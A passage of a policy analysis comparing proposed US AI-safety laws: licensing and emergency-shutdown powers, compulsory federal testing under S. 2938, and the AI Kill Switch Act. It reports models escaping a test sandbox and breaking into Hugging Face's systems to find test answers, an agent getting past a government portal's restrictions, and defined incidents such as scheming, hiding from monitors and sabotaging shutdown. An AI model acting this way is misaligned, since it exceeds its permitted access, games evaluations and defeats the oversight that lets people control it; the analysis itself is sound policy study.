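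Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the act in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* and included weather forecasting among the systems it would govern. Green-Lowe (2024) replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the act explicitly exempts weather models. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, both overstated their case, because weather models would go through the fast track, which requires a two-page form. That is a small burden, but not an exemption.

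They also disagreed about open-source projects. Chilson wrote that these would have to track all their users and check that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called the claim about tracking false. He wrote that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the rules fairly. These points do not answer the objection, because a free application could still fail if the criteria required something that an open-source project can't provide.

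Mowshowitz thought the act would in effect ban high-concern models with open weights. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot trace its use, keep it out of countries without safety laws, prevent risky modifications or shut it down. Users can also train away its alignment. By his count, such a model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment. The act nevertheless directs officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of withdrawing a model, and it forbids automatic refusals. Mowshowitz, who supported the act's aims, would have preferred it to state openly that dangerous open-weight models would be illegal.

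For models of extremely high concern, the agency would consider whether developers had mathematical proofs of alignment and whether the model was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate by itself or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz expected almost any such model to fail these tests. The tier would in effect ban these models until someone knew how to meet its conditions, but the drafters let the agency set the tier's threshold. The deadline for the tier's deployment rules would come up to 18 months after the deadline for defining it, and the ordinary high-concern permits would presumably apply in the meantime.

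### The emergency powers

Under the permit system, officials could stop a model if its developer failed to satisfy them. The emergency powers would let the government stop a model that already had a permit, or stop the whole industry. Either the administrator or the President could declare an emergency.

The administrator could act without prior approval. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe replied that Chilson had overstated the period and that the powers "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval".

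Neither man quoted the clause, but their figures can both be right. Most likely, an order could last up to six months but would end after two unless the President approved it. They were arguing about how long the administrator could act without the President, and Green-Lowe's answer to that is better because he was responsible for writing and editing the act and included the condition that Chilson left out. He did not deny that one official could start the shutdown or that it could cover the whole industry.

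Two months is still a long time. A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete two 10^26-operation training runs in 58 days, and a company whose models were all offline would lose two months of revenue. But the deadline makes the President responsible for whether an order continues. If the administrator issued an order on 1 March and the President did nothing, it would lapse around the end of April.

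The President could also declare an emergency because of an AI-related risk to national security. According to Mowshowitz, a declaration could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. If the year ran from the President's declaration, an emergency the administrator started could last about 14 months before Congress had to vote.

During a presidential emergency the government could:

- suspend permits or stop activities related to frontier AI, including training;
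- impose safety precautions on a developer;
- seize model weights;
- limit access to hardware;
- declare a general moratorium.

A final clause allows any other action, consistent with the act, that the administrator considers necessary to protect against "an imminent major security risk". The clause therefore applies only when the danger is imminent, but it can apply before any harm has occurred. The President declares the emergency, but the administrator would judge whether the danger is imminent.

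With these orders, the government could intervene at every stage by stopping a training run, suspending a company's permit to hold the weights or cutting off public access to a hosted model. If people had already downloaded a very large open-weight model, limits on hardware might at least make it harder to run.

According to Chilson, officials could enforce these rules by seizing and destroying hardware and software, posting guards, removing people from buildings and taking "full possession and control" of sites and equipment. They could also call on the FBI and federal marshals. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. The same penalty would apply to anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit. The maximum prison term under S. 5616 is 10 years.

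Mowshowitz thought the felony penalties were acceptable because most of them apply only to people who knowingly break the rules. But he found that the lesser offences created a perverse incentive not to apply for a permit if a developer expected to be refused. A developer who never applied would commit a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year, while one who applied, was refused and went ahead anyway would commit a felony.

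Companies that receive an emergency order have less protection. The appeals board procedure covers permit applications, and Mowshowitz mentions no separate appeal against emergency orders. A company could presumably sue over an administrator's order under ordinary administrative law, but a presidential declaration would be harder to challenge because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President's own decisions. The group's 2024 announcement does not mention compensation. A data centre owner who had done nothing wrong could apparently lose expensive equipment and have to rely on the Constitution's general rule that the government must pay for property it takes.

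Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but defended these. He saw no sensible alternative to letting a President shut down an AI system that the President believed posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, and he suspected that presidents could already do so in practice. His argument supports having some such power, but it does not show that the administrator needs to be able to act alone for two months, or that the power has to include destroying hardware.

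### Stricter rules and weaker checks

The agency could also stop models without declaring an emergency, by tightening its definitions. If it lowered the threshold for high-concern models, developers whose models fell just below the old threshold would need permits. The act makes such changes unusually easy to introduce and hard to reverse, and its critics' best arguments were about this.

The Congressional Review Act normally delays a major new rule for 60 days so that Congress can consider blocking it. The President can waive the delay in an emergency. The model act would let the administrator waive it whenever waiting would hinder reducing or containing a major security risk. The text quoted by Mowshowitz expressly preserves Congress's power to overturn a rule by joint resolution, so Chilson's claim that this and other provisions would exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review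 Act is overstated.

A second provision weakens that power. An agency normally cannot reissue a rule in substantially the same form after Congress has rejected it. Under the model act, a rule would count as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^25 operations, the agency could reissue it with a stricter threshold of 8 × 10^24. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about this provision and wanted to remove it.

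Courts would also have less discretion. A judge could not weaken or set aside a stricter definition or scoring rule without clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Mowshowitz was not happy with the clause but thought its two exceptions would let courts deal with serious overreach. However, such strong evidence of safety may not exist for a new kind of model, so the first exception looks nearly useless in practice, and a company would probably have to rely on the second.

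Under another clause, courts are to amend any unconstitutional part of the act so that it still reduces risk as far as the Constitution permits. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, took this to mean that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz read it as a request to save as much of the law as possible, which is closer to the wording. American courts generally avoid rewriting statutes, so they would probably not follow this clause.

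The draft also shows signs of haste. Its section on rules refers to emergency powers in Section 11, which deals with appeals, but those powers are in Section 16. Even so, an experienced political operative whom Mowshowitz consulted called the act professionally drafted and "a very good v1". The operative objected mainly to creating a new agency, because an existing one would already have staff and procedures for enforcement. Mowshowitz considered the act forceful and thoughtful. He supported its monitoring of chips and training, its permits for dangerous models and its protection for whistleblowers, but thought it required too much too soon and left too many decisions to the agency. Robins worried that the scheme depended on senior officials who believed in its purpose.

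### The 2025 act

The Center for AI Policy (2025) released a narrower version, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025. The emergency powers survived.

| | 2024 act | 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Registration from 10^24 operations; permits for high-concern models | General-purpose models from developers that spend at least $1 billion on training |
| Permits described | Hardware, training, weights, deployment | Deployment |
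| Main safety check | Panels of officials, with private evaluators | Private audits, which a federal office reviews |
| Chip reporting | Any transfer of a covered chip | Wholesalers selling at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter |
| Private lawsuits | Strict liability and a right to sue | Groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Emergency powers | Yes | Yes, with compensation for innocent parties |

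The $1 billion exemption is the largest change. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations on the chips used in the earlier calculations, roughly 700 times the old threshold for medium concern. A single run of 10^26 operations would cost only about $139 million. According to the announcement, the exemption applies to developers who spend less than $1 billion, so the act might count a company's spending across several models. Even then, the act would not cover a small developer that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

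Under the new scheme, independent auditors would have to confirm that a developer had adequate safeguards before it could get a deployment permit. A Frontier AI Administration, smaller than the agency in the first act, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards or block the model. Green-Lowe thought compulsory audits would strengthen evaluators' bargaining power. He wrote that companies were free to limit evaluators' access and often gave them a preliminary version of a model that lacked some of the final version's capabilities.

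He called the second act "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. But because it required permits only for deployment, officials would have no routine opportunity to refuse a training run or stop a company from using its own model internally. They would have to use the emergency powers to do either, which made those powers more important than in the first act, although the rest of the second act was milder.

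Green-Lowe described those powers as a means of immediate action when a system "is in the process of causing catastrophic harm or escaping from human control". If the statute follows his description, it is narrower than the 2024 wording about imminent risk, because a system would already have to be doing something dangerous. He acknowledged that the powers would not help with every disaster, since some would happen too quickly for any government to respond and others slowly enough for Congress to pass a law. The powers were for cases in between, when a rogue system or a reckless developer needed days or weeks to seize power.

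He also argued that without a statute, officials might lose time working out what they were allowed to do, or might panic and nationalise the whole industry over a marginal threat. This is a good argument for deciding the procedure in advance, but it works best if the powers are specific. The 2024 act's catch-all clause would have left some of the same uncertainty.

By 2025 the group was no longer asking for a halt in development, although its founders thought governments would probably need to prevent unsafe work for years. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably do more for safety than audits, if governments could agree on one and enforce it. But when his staff raised a ban or pause with congressional aides, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, while proposing audits got them invited back.

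He still hoped to make a later pause possible. The government had no list of the country's data centres and too few specialists to decide which models counted as advanced. If it ordered a moratorium without preparation, he expected it to need several months before it could tell particular companies to stop. The chip reports and the new office would give it that information in advance. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the 2025 act, and it holds even if the audits miss some dangerous models.

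### What became of the acts

Neither act appears to have found a sponsor in Congress. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a LessWrong post, quoted Politico Pro's launch-day report that the bill had no sponsor, and Chilson's article later found the same. In July 2024 the group published *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), which contains three short proposals on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. It chose these easier proposals because an election year left little time for major legislation.

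The group had some influence on other people's bills. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and Green-Lowe wrote that three offices had accepted its edits to their AI legislation, including stronger powers for a safety office and more financial independence for safety officials. He did not name the offices, citing Washington convention, and none of the three bills passed. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the group invited members of Congress to use any part of its text without giving credit, which makes its influence harder to trace. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act also rely on private verification, but that alone is not evidence that their sponsors got the idea from the Center for AI Policy.

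By then the organisation had $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of May 2025. It needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten. Several large funders of AI safety work had turned it down. According to Green-Lowe, they gave no specific criticism of its work, though some preferred other projects or no longer considered politics an effective route to AI safety. The group soon closed. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, written during what it called its "last normal week", it reported that it had just finished estimating what the model legislation would cost the government and the industry.

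## Compulsory federal testing: the AI Risk Evaluation Act

A licensing law needs a standard for deciding which models are safe enough to release. S. 5616 gave its new office a year to design one, and the Center for AI Policy left the passing thresholds to a future agency. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing in 2023, but in September 2025 they called for the government to first test the most capable models, and for Congress to choose permanent powers once it had the results.

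Without evidence, Congress could set a pass mark that keeps harmless models off the market or lets dangerous ones through. The companies hold most of the evidence, and under a voluntary scheme they decide how much evaluators see. Supporters of testing therefore want to make it compulsory now and choose between licences, standards and other controls later. One stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, is to ensure that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing". In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing.

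This argument depends on there being time to wait for the results. A test can measure how much a model helps a novice make a toxin, but Congress would still have to decide how much help justified blocking a useful product.

### What developers would have to do

The bill covers any AI system that a developer trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike S. 5616, it does not require the system to be general-purpose or suited to dangerous fields, so a weather model trained at that scale would count. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. Biometric Update suggests that this process is meant to keep the threshold realistic as training methods improve. It is hardly easier than amending the act, since a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the President.

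The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The department owns the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The programme's red teams would have to be as expert as sophisticated attackers and use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) expected in the real world. Where feasible, the programme would arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found.

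Developers would have two duties. They would have to participate in the programme, and they would have to give the Secretary whatever materials it needed, on request. These could include:

- the system's underlying code;
- its training data;
- its weights;
- the interface or other software through which it runs;
- details of its training and architecture.

The Energy Department could use the weights to run a model on its own machines and retrain it to see how easily the safeguards could be removed. It would not have to rely on developers' own tests, whereas S. 5616 does rely on them.

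The tests would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines as incidents involving any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist organisation or other enemy of the United States could use the system as a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
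- scheming, meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do;
- an attempt at any of these.

Loss of control and scheming are the main risks that S. 5616 leaves out. The definition of loss of control is very broad and includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that wrote 300 words when its operator had set a limit of 200 would meet it. The broad definition does little harm while the list only guides what the programme measures, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether a model passes or fails under a later law.

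A developer that neglected either duty, or deployed a covered system without fulfilling both, would be liable for a fine of at least $1 million a day, the amount S. 5616 sets as its maximum. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, more than two and a half times the estimated $139 million cost of a 10^26-operation training run. Biometric Update expects the size of the fines to deter companies from treating them as a cost of doing business. For the very largest companies, that may depend on whether courts go above the minimum.

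### Whether a failed test blocks release

Commentators disagree about what happens to a model that does badly in the tests. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a developer could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes "testing and approval before deployment" and quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), which draws on a memo about the bill, reports only that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements.

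The text supports Axios. Nobody may deploy an advanced system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", and subsection (a) contains only the duties to participate and to hand over materials. The bill has no safety criteria or pass mark, and it gives no official the job of approving a model. **Once a developer has fulfilled both duties, it may release the model even if the tests went badly.**

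S. 2938 itself would give the Energy Secretary no way to stop the release of a model that testing had found dangerous. If a red team got a workable plan for a dangerous pathogen out of a new model in one afternoon, the programme would describe the danger in its report and suggest safeguards. The bill calls these safeguards "recommended", so the developer could ignore them and release the model the next morning. The Secretary could warn Congress or ask another department to use its own powers, such as the export controls that the administration applied to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

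The bill does not define "participate". A Secretary might therefore argue that a developer does not count as participating until the tests are over, which is a reasonable reading, although the text does not expressly require anyone to wait for results. A Secretary might also argue that participating includes following the programme's safety advice. That argument would probably fail in court, because it would turn recommendations into orders and because, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

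Delay would be a more practical way to hold a model back. The bill sets no deadline for completing a test and no limit on requests for materials, so a hostile Secretary could keep asking for more. A developer could challenge unreasonable demands under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the bill provides no appeal of its own. Ball's "veto point" is therefore wrong as a description of the legal power, though it identifies a way officials might abuse the testing programme.

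| Situation | Could the developer release the model? |
|---|---|
| It refuses to hand over the weights on request | No |
| It cooperates, and the tests find no serious danger | Yes |
| It cooperates, and the tests find a serious danger | Yes |
| It cooperates but ignores the recommended safeguards | Almost certainly |
| It cooperates, but the tests are unfinished | Unclear |
| It cooperates on this model but refuses a request about another covered model | No |

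The last row follows from the words "that person", which apply the condition to the developer as a whole, so one refusal would put all its covered models at risk. This probably includes hosted models already on the market, because "deploy" includes providing access, which a company does as long as it keeps a model online. A company that stopped cooperating might therefore have to withdraw its existing products. S. 2938 would penalise the lack of cooperation however safe or dangerous the products were. S. 5616 has no comparable provision.

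Like the veto in S. 5616, the bar covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it does not apply to internal use. The bill has no effective date, so the bar would apply from enactment, but the programme might not open for another 90 days. Under a literal reading, nobody could lawfully release a covered model in the meantime, because there would be no programme to participate in. A court would probably avoid that result, but adding one sentence to the bill would remove the problem.

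### The plan for permanent powers

Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. It would have to draw on the test results and cover standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. The Secretary would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that oversight might need.

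The plan would include an analysis of several capabilities that make a model harder to control, including self-replication, scheming and "automated AI development capabilities". The last of these means that a model can do some of the research that produces its successor, so a company using it internally might progress faster than regulators expected. The Secretary would have to report on this ability, but finding it would not trigger any restriction.

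A separate list of the programme's tasks includes developing options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". To count as superintelligence, a system would need to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most fields, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. This is a lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence as far beyond human ability, since matching people in most fields is enough. But the bill would only require officials to develop options, and the government could not take over a company without further legal authority.

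S. 2938 therefore defers almost all of the halt power. The government could immediately enforce only a ban on releases by companies that refuse to cooperate. Stopping a dangerous model from a cooperative company would take a second act of Congress, and the bill includes no fast procedure for voting on the Secretary's plan. If the President signed S. 2938 on 1 January 2027, the programme would be due by 1 April and the plan by 27 December. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the programme would end in January 2034 unless Congress renewed it.

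The bill's deadlines support arguments on both sides. Had it become law on the day Hawley introduced it, the programme would have been due by 28 December 2025. The Energy Department could then have spent months testing models before the incidents of summer 2026, in which some models escaped their developers' control. But the plan would not have been due until after those incidents, on 24 September 2026, and the government would still have had no new power to stop a cooperative company from releasing a model.

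### MIRI's assessment and the charge of disguised regulation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an author from its technical governance team wrote of the bill that "overall, it looks great to me". The author correctly read the bill as requiring disclosure of information before deployment and thought it would give the government badly needed knowledge. The author also praised the bill's attention to loss of control and scheming, and saw its mention of nationalisation as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously.

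The author acknowledged that the act would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early, but valued it for creating expertise, institutions and a precedent for imposing costs on developers, "even small ones". The author wanted the plan to explain how the United States would prevent anyone from building superintelligence abroad, probably through international agreements. The author also wanted developers to have to disclose information before they trained a model or used it internally.

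The bill comes closer to meeting the second request than the post suggests. Its definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", and developers must provide materials whether or not they plan a release, so the Secretary could arguably ask about a model used only by the company's staff. But nobody would have to tell the Secretary that the model existed, and it might not count as an advanced system until its training had passed 10^26 operations. MIRI's criticism therefore holds in practice. A duty to notify the government before a large training run, which the Romney group proposed in April 2024 and then dropped, would fix much of this.

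Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomed the bill as "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. But ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a permanent law to include a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause the deployment of a dangerous model, and S. 2938 has no such procedure.

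Other critics thought the bill already went too far. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on a chemical facility security blog, accepted that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory authority over developers. But he argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines was still "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly become an active one. He noted that the bill doesn't forbid the department to regulate, doesn't limit its sharing of companies' information and doesn't provide new money.

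Coyle is right that compulsory disclosure is a form of regulation. His claim that the department could extend its own powers is weaker, because an agency needs authority from Congress, and a statute doesn't grant a power by failing to mention it. The sponsors are also open about the possible next step. The bill requires the Secretary to recommend licensing rules, which Congress could reject. Existing law exempts trade secrets and classified material from public records requests, and officials who disclose trade secrets without authority can face prosecution. A clause on sharing information within the government would still be useful.

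The security of the weights is a more serious concern. The Foundation for American Innovation raised it about a later version of the programme, which Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included in a wide-ranging discussion draft. Her office announced the draft on 18 March 2026 in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the draft has the same duty to participate and the same bar on deployment until the developer complies. It too appears to let a cooperative developer release a model that tests badly. Most of the draft would take effect 180 days after enactment, which would leave time to open the programme before the bar applied.

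The Foundation for American Innovation objected in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) that the government would be collecting some of the most valuable files in any industry. It counted 159 successful cyber intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a site that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. If a model were stolen from the government, a later halt order could not stop the thieves from using it.

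Supporters can reply that the bill allows the Secretary to ask for weights but does not require it. Officials could test some models on the company's own machines, or keep weights on computers not connected to the internet. These precautions are sensible, but S. 2938 lets the department decide whether to take them. Congress could require them without weakening the tests.

The think tank also argued that the programme would duplicate CAISI, which already works with developers and the national laboratories, and that Congress would be requiring it without funding it. The funding objection applies equally to S. 2938. A department with few testers would either produce shallow reports or keep companies waiting. The think tank preferred CAISI's voluntary partnerships to "a kind of 'FDA for AI models'". But CAISI's voluntary tests depend on what companies agree to share, and outsiders may not learn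 the terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who warned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough". He wanted the government to collect reports of harm after release so that it could learn how models behaved in use and respond. S. 2938 requires annual updates to Congress but no standing system for reporting incidents.

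### The push for a vote and Cantwell's framework

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill-tracking page, lists no action since. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on this 2025 text. Solender linked to S. 2938 as introduced in his report and mentioned no newer version. In their letter to congressional leaders, the senators argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites and systems and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

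The incidents are a stronger argument for government testing than for this bill as an emergency response. The programme could test whether a model tended to break into other systems, and the developer might delay release after seeing the report. But the programme could not order the developer to shut down a swarm of agents. If a model escaped during the developer's own tests, the bar on deployment would not apply.

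The push did not produce a vote. Everett and Gold reported on 29 September that wider negotiations had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). At a hearing the next day, Hawley promoted a separate, forthcoming bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

Maria Cantwell had meanwhile come to support compulsory rather than voluntary testing. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill under which CAISI would develop voluntary standards. Then OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing the following week, Cantwell insisted that federal experts lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies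 to Lead Testing*. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told her that the government already employed the necessary biologists and nuclear weapons experts.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would set standards without waiting for a year of test results. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, would write safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. Government and outside testers would then examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested that national security experts might test whether models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might check whether agents deceived their operators.

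Continuous testing and the framework's duty to report safety incidents would both answer part of Ho's objection. Reportable incidents include "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. The framework also calls for closer oversight of systems whose capacity for self-improvement might let them bypass safety controls. S. 2938 would only require the Energy Secretary to study and report on automated AI development.

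The framework does not specify whether failing to meet a standard would block a model's release. It has no legislative text, and the aide said negotiations would determine the enforcement mechanism, which could include civil or criminal penalties. A fine for releasing a substandard model might deter a company, but it would not give officials the power to stop the release. If Cantwell wants a halt power, her bill will have to specify which official holds it and what that official can do when a model fails a test.

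Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that any federal framework must override state laws, because a patchwork of rules would be costly and confusing. Before the midterm elections, Roll Call noted that Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate. They won it, so from January she may have considerable influence over compulsory testing and whether federal law overrides state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce their bill then if they still want a vote on it.

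## Shutdown orders from Homeland Security: the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary issue emergency orders and require companies to be able to switch their models off. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

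### The Hugging Face incident

Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals for the test. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers. They also got into four accounts on other services. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggested that the models were only trying to solve the test.

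Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers, so no official had to order a halt. Hugging Face announced the attack the week before OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source. If the attack had still been going on, the Secretary would have needed to find out whose model was responsible before issuing an order.

OpenAI's disclosure explains the bill's timing better than its wording, since the copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors nevertheless present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion and to the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The emergency power would probably have covered neither incident because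 of how the bill defines its terms.

### Who would have to keep an off switch

A model above the bill's $100 million compute threshold creates duties for a company only if the company meets three further conditions in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives:

- it operates such a model, or a system that incorporates one;
- it offers the model to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
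- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the model in the previous calendar year.

The third condition creates a gap because, read literally, it requires the $500 million to come from the model in question. Broadband Breakfast summarises the revenue test the same way. A model that went on sale in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would have no duties for it until January 2028, by which time the company might have replaced it. A court might instead count revenue from all of a company's covered models, which would better fit the bill's purpose.

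Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered models by rule. The rule would have to take account of the burden on small businesses, the models' national security uses and how developers make weights available. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

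A second rule, also due within 90 days, would require covered companies to maintain these shutdown abilities. The Secretary would have to consider adding a graduated system of milder measures for when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. The rule might therefore require a company to slow a model before any harm occurred. CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down would be due three months after the binding rule, which seems like the wrong order.

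Companies would also have to report each covered incident to the Secretary within 15 days of learning about it. That is too slow for an emergency, but faster than some recent reporting. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities did not hear of it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Because the deadline would depend on when the company learned of an incident, a company with poor monitoring could leave one unreported for months without breaking the rule.

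### What the Secretary could order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct by a model kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
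- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is so broad that a coding agent would arguably meet it by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. But the Secretary's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so one deleted test could not reasonably justify shutting down a whole model. The measures range from suspending an account to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement.

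The list does not include dangers that have not yet caused an incident. Brad Carson of ARI praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That describes the graduated measures the rule might require of companies, but not the Secretary's own power. If researchers discovered that a released model could design a pathogen, but nobody had yet used it to do so, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident before acting.

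In Anthropic's case, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. A weakness in a model's safeguards is not a covered incident, so the Commerce Department would still have had to rely on the export law that Lieu's office called an awkward tool for the job.

The Hugging Face intrusion fails to qualify as an incident for a different reason. All four kinds of incident must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began inside a test. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the models left it, because the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" that way, and the models were still working on the test when they entered Hugging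 Face's systems.

The bill's text lets the Secretary revise only the definitions of the companies and the technology, so changing the exemption for tests would take an act of Congress. Roll Call, by contrast, reported that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covered, which would let CISA fix this problem itself. The simplest amendment would limit the exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

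| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report a covered incident | Company | 15 days after learning of it |
| Issue an order | Secretary | None |
| Preserve weights and records, notify users, confirm compliance | Company | As soon as practicable |
| Verify compliance by audit or inspection | Secretary | None |
| Ask for reconsideration | Company | 48 hours after the order |
| Decide on reconsideration | Secretary | 5 days; no answer counts as a refusal |
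| Ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review | Company | 60 days after the order |
| Lift the order | Not specified | None |

An order has no expiry date, unlike the administrator's orders in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 act. A company that received an order on 1 March could ask for reconsideration until 3 March and would have its answer by 8 March. After that it would depend on the court, which has no deadline. Neither the request nor the court petition automatically suspends the order, although the court could presumably suspend it while considering the case. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but Congress does not have to vote on it.

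A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil fine of up to $20 million a day. For other breaches, such as having no working shutdown mechanism, the maximum is $2 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day from its model, so a daily fine of $20 million would quickly ruin the business. If a company took in more than $7.3 billion a year from the model, its daily revenue would exceed the largest daily fine.

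The Secretary also has to give notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing a fine, which takes time. Against a very large company, the Secretary's power to ask the Attorney General to sue is probably more useful than a fine. A judge could order the company to comply and hold its executives in contempt if they refused.

### The case for requiring a working switch

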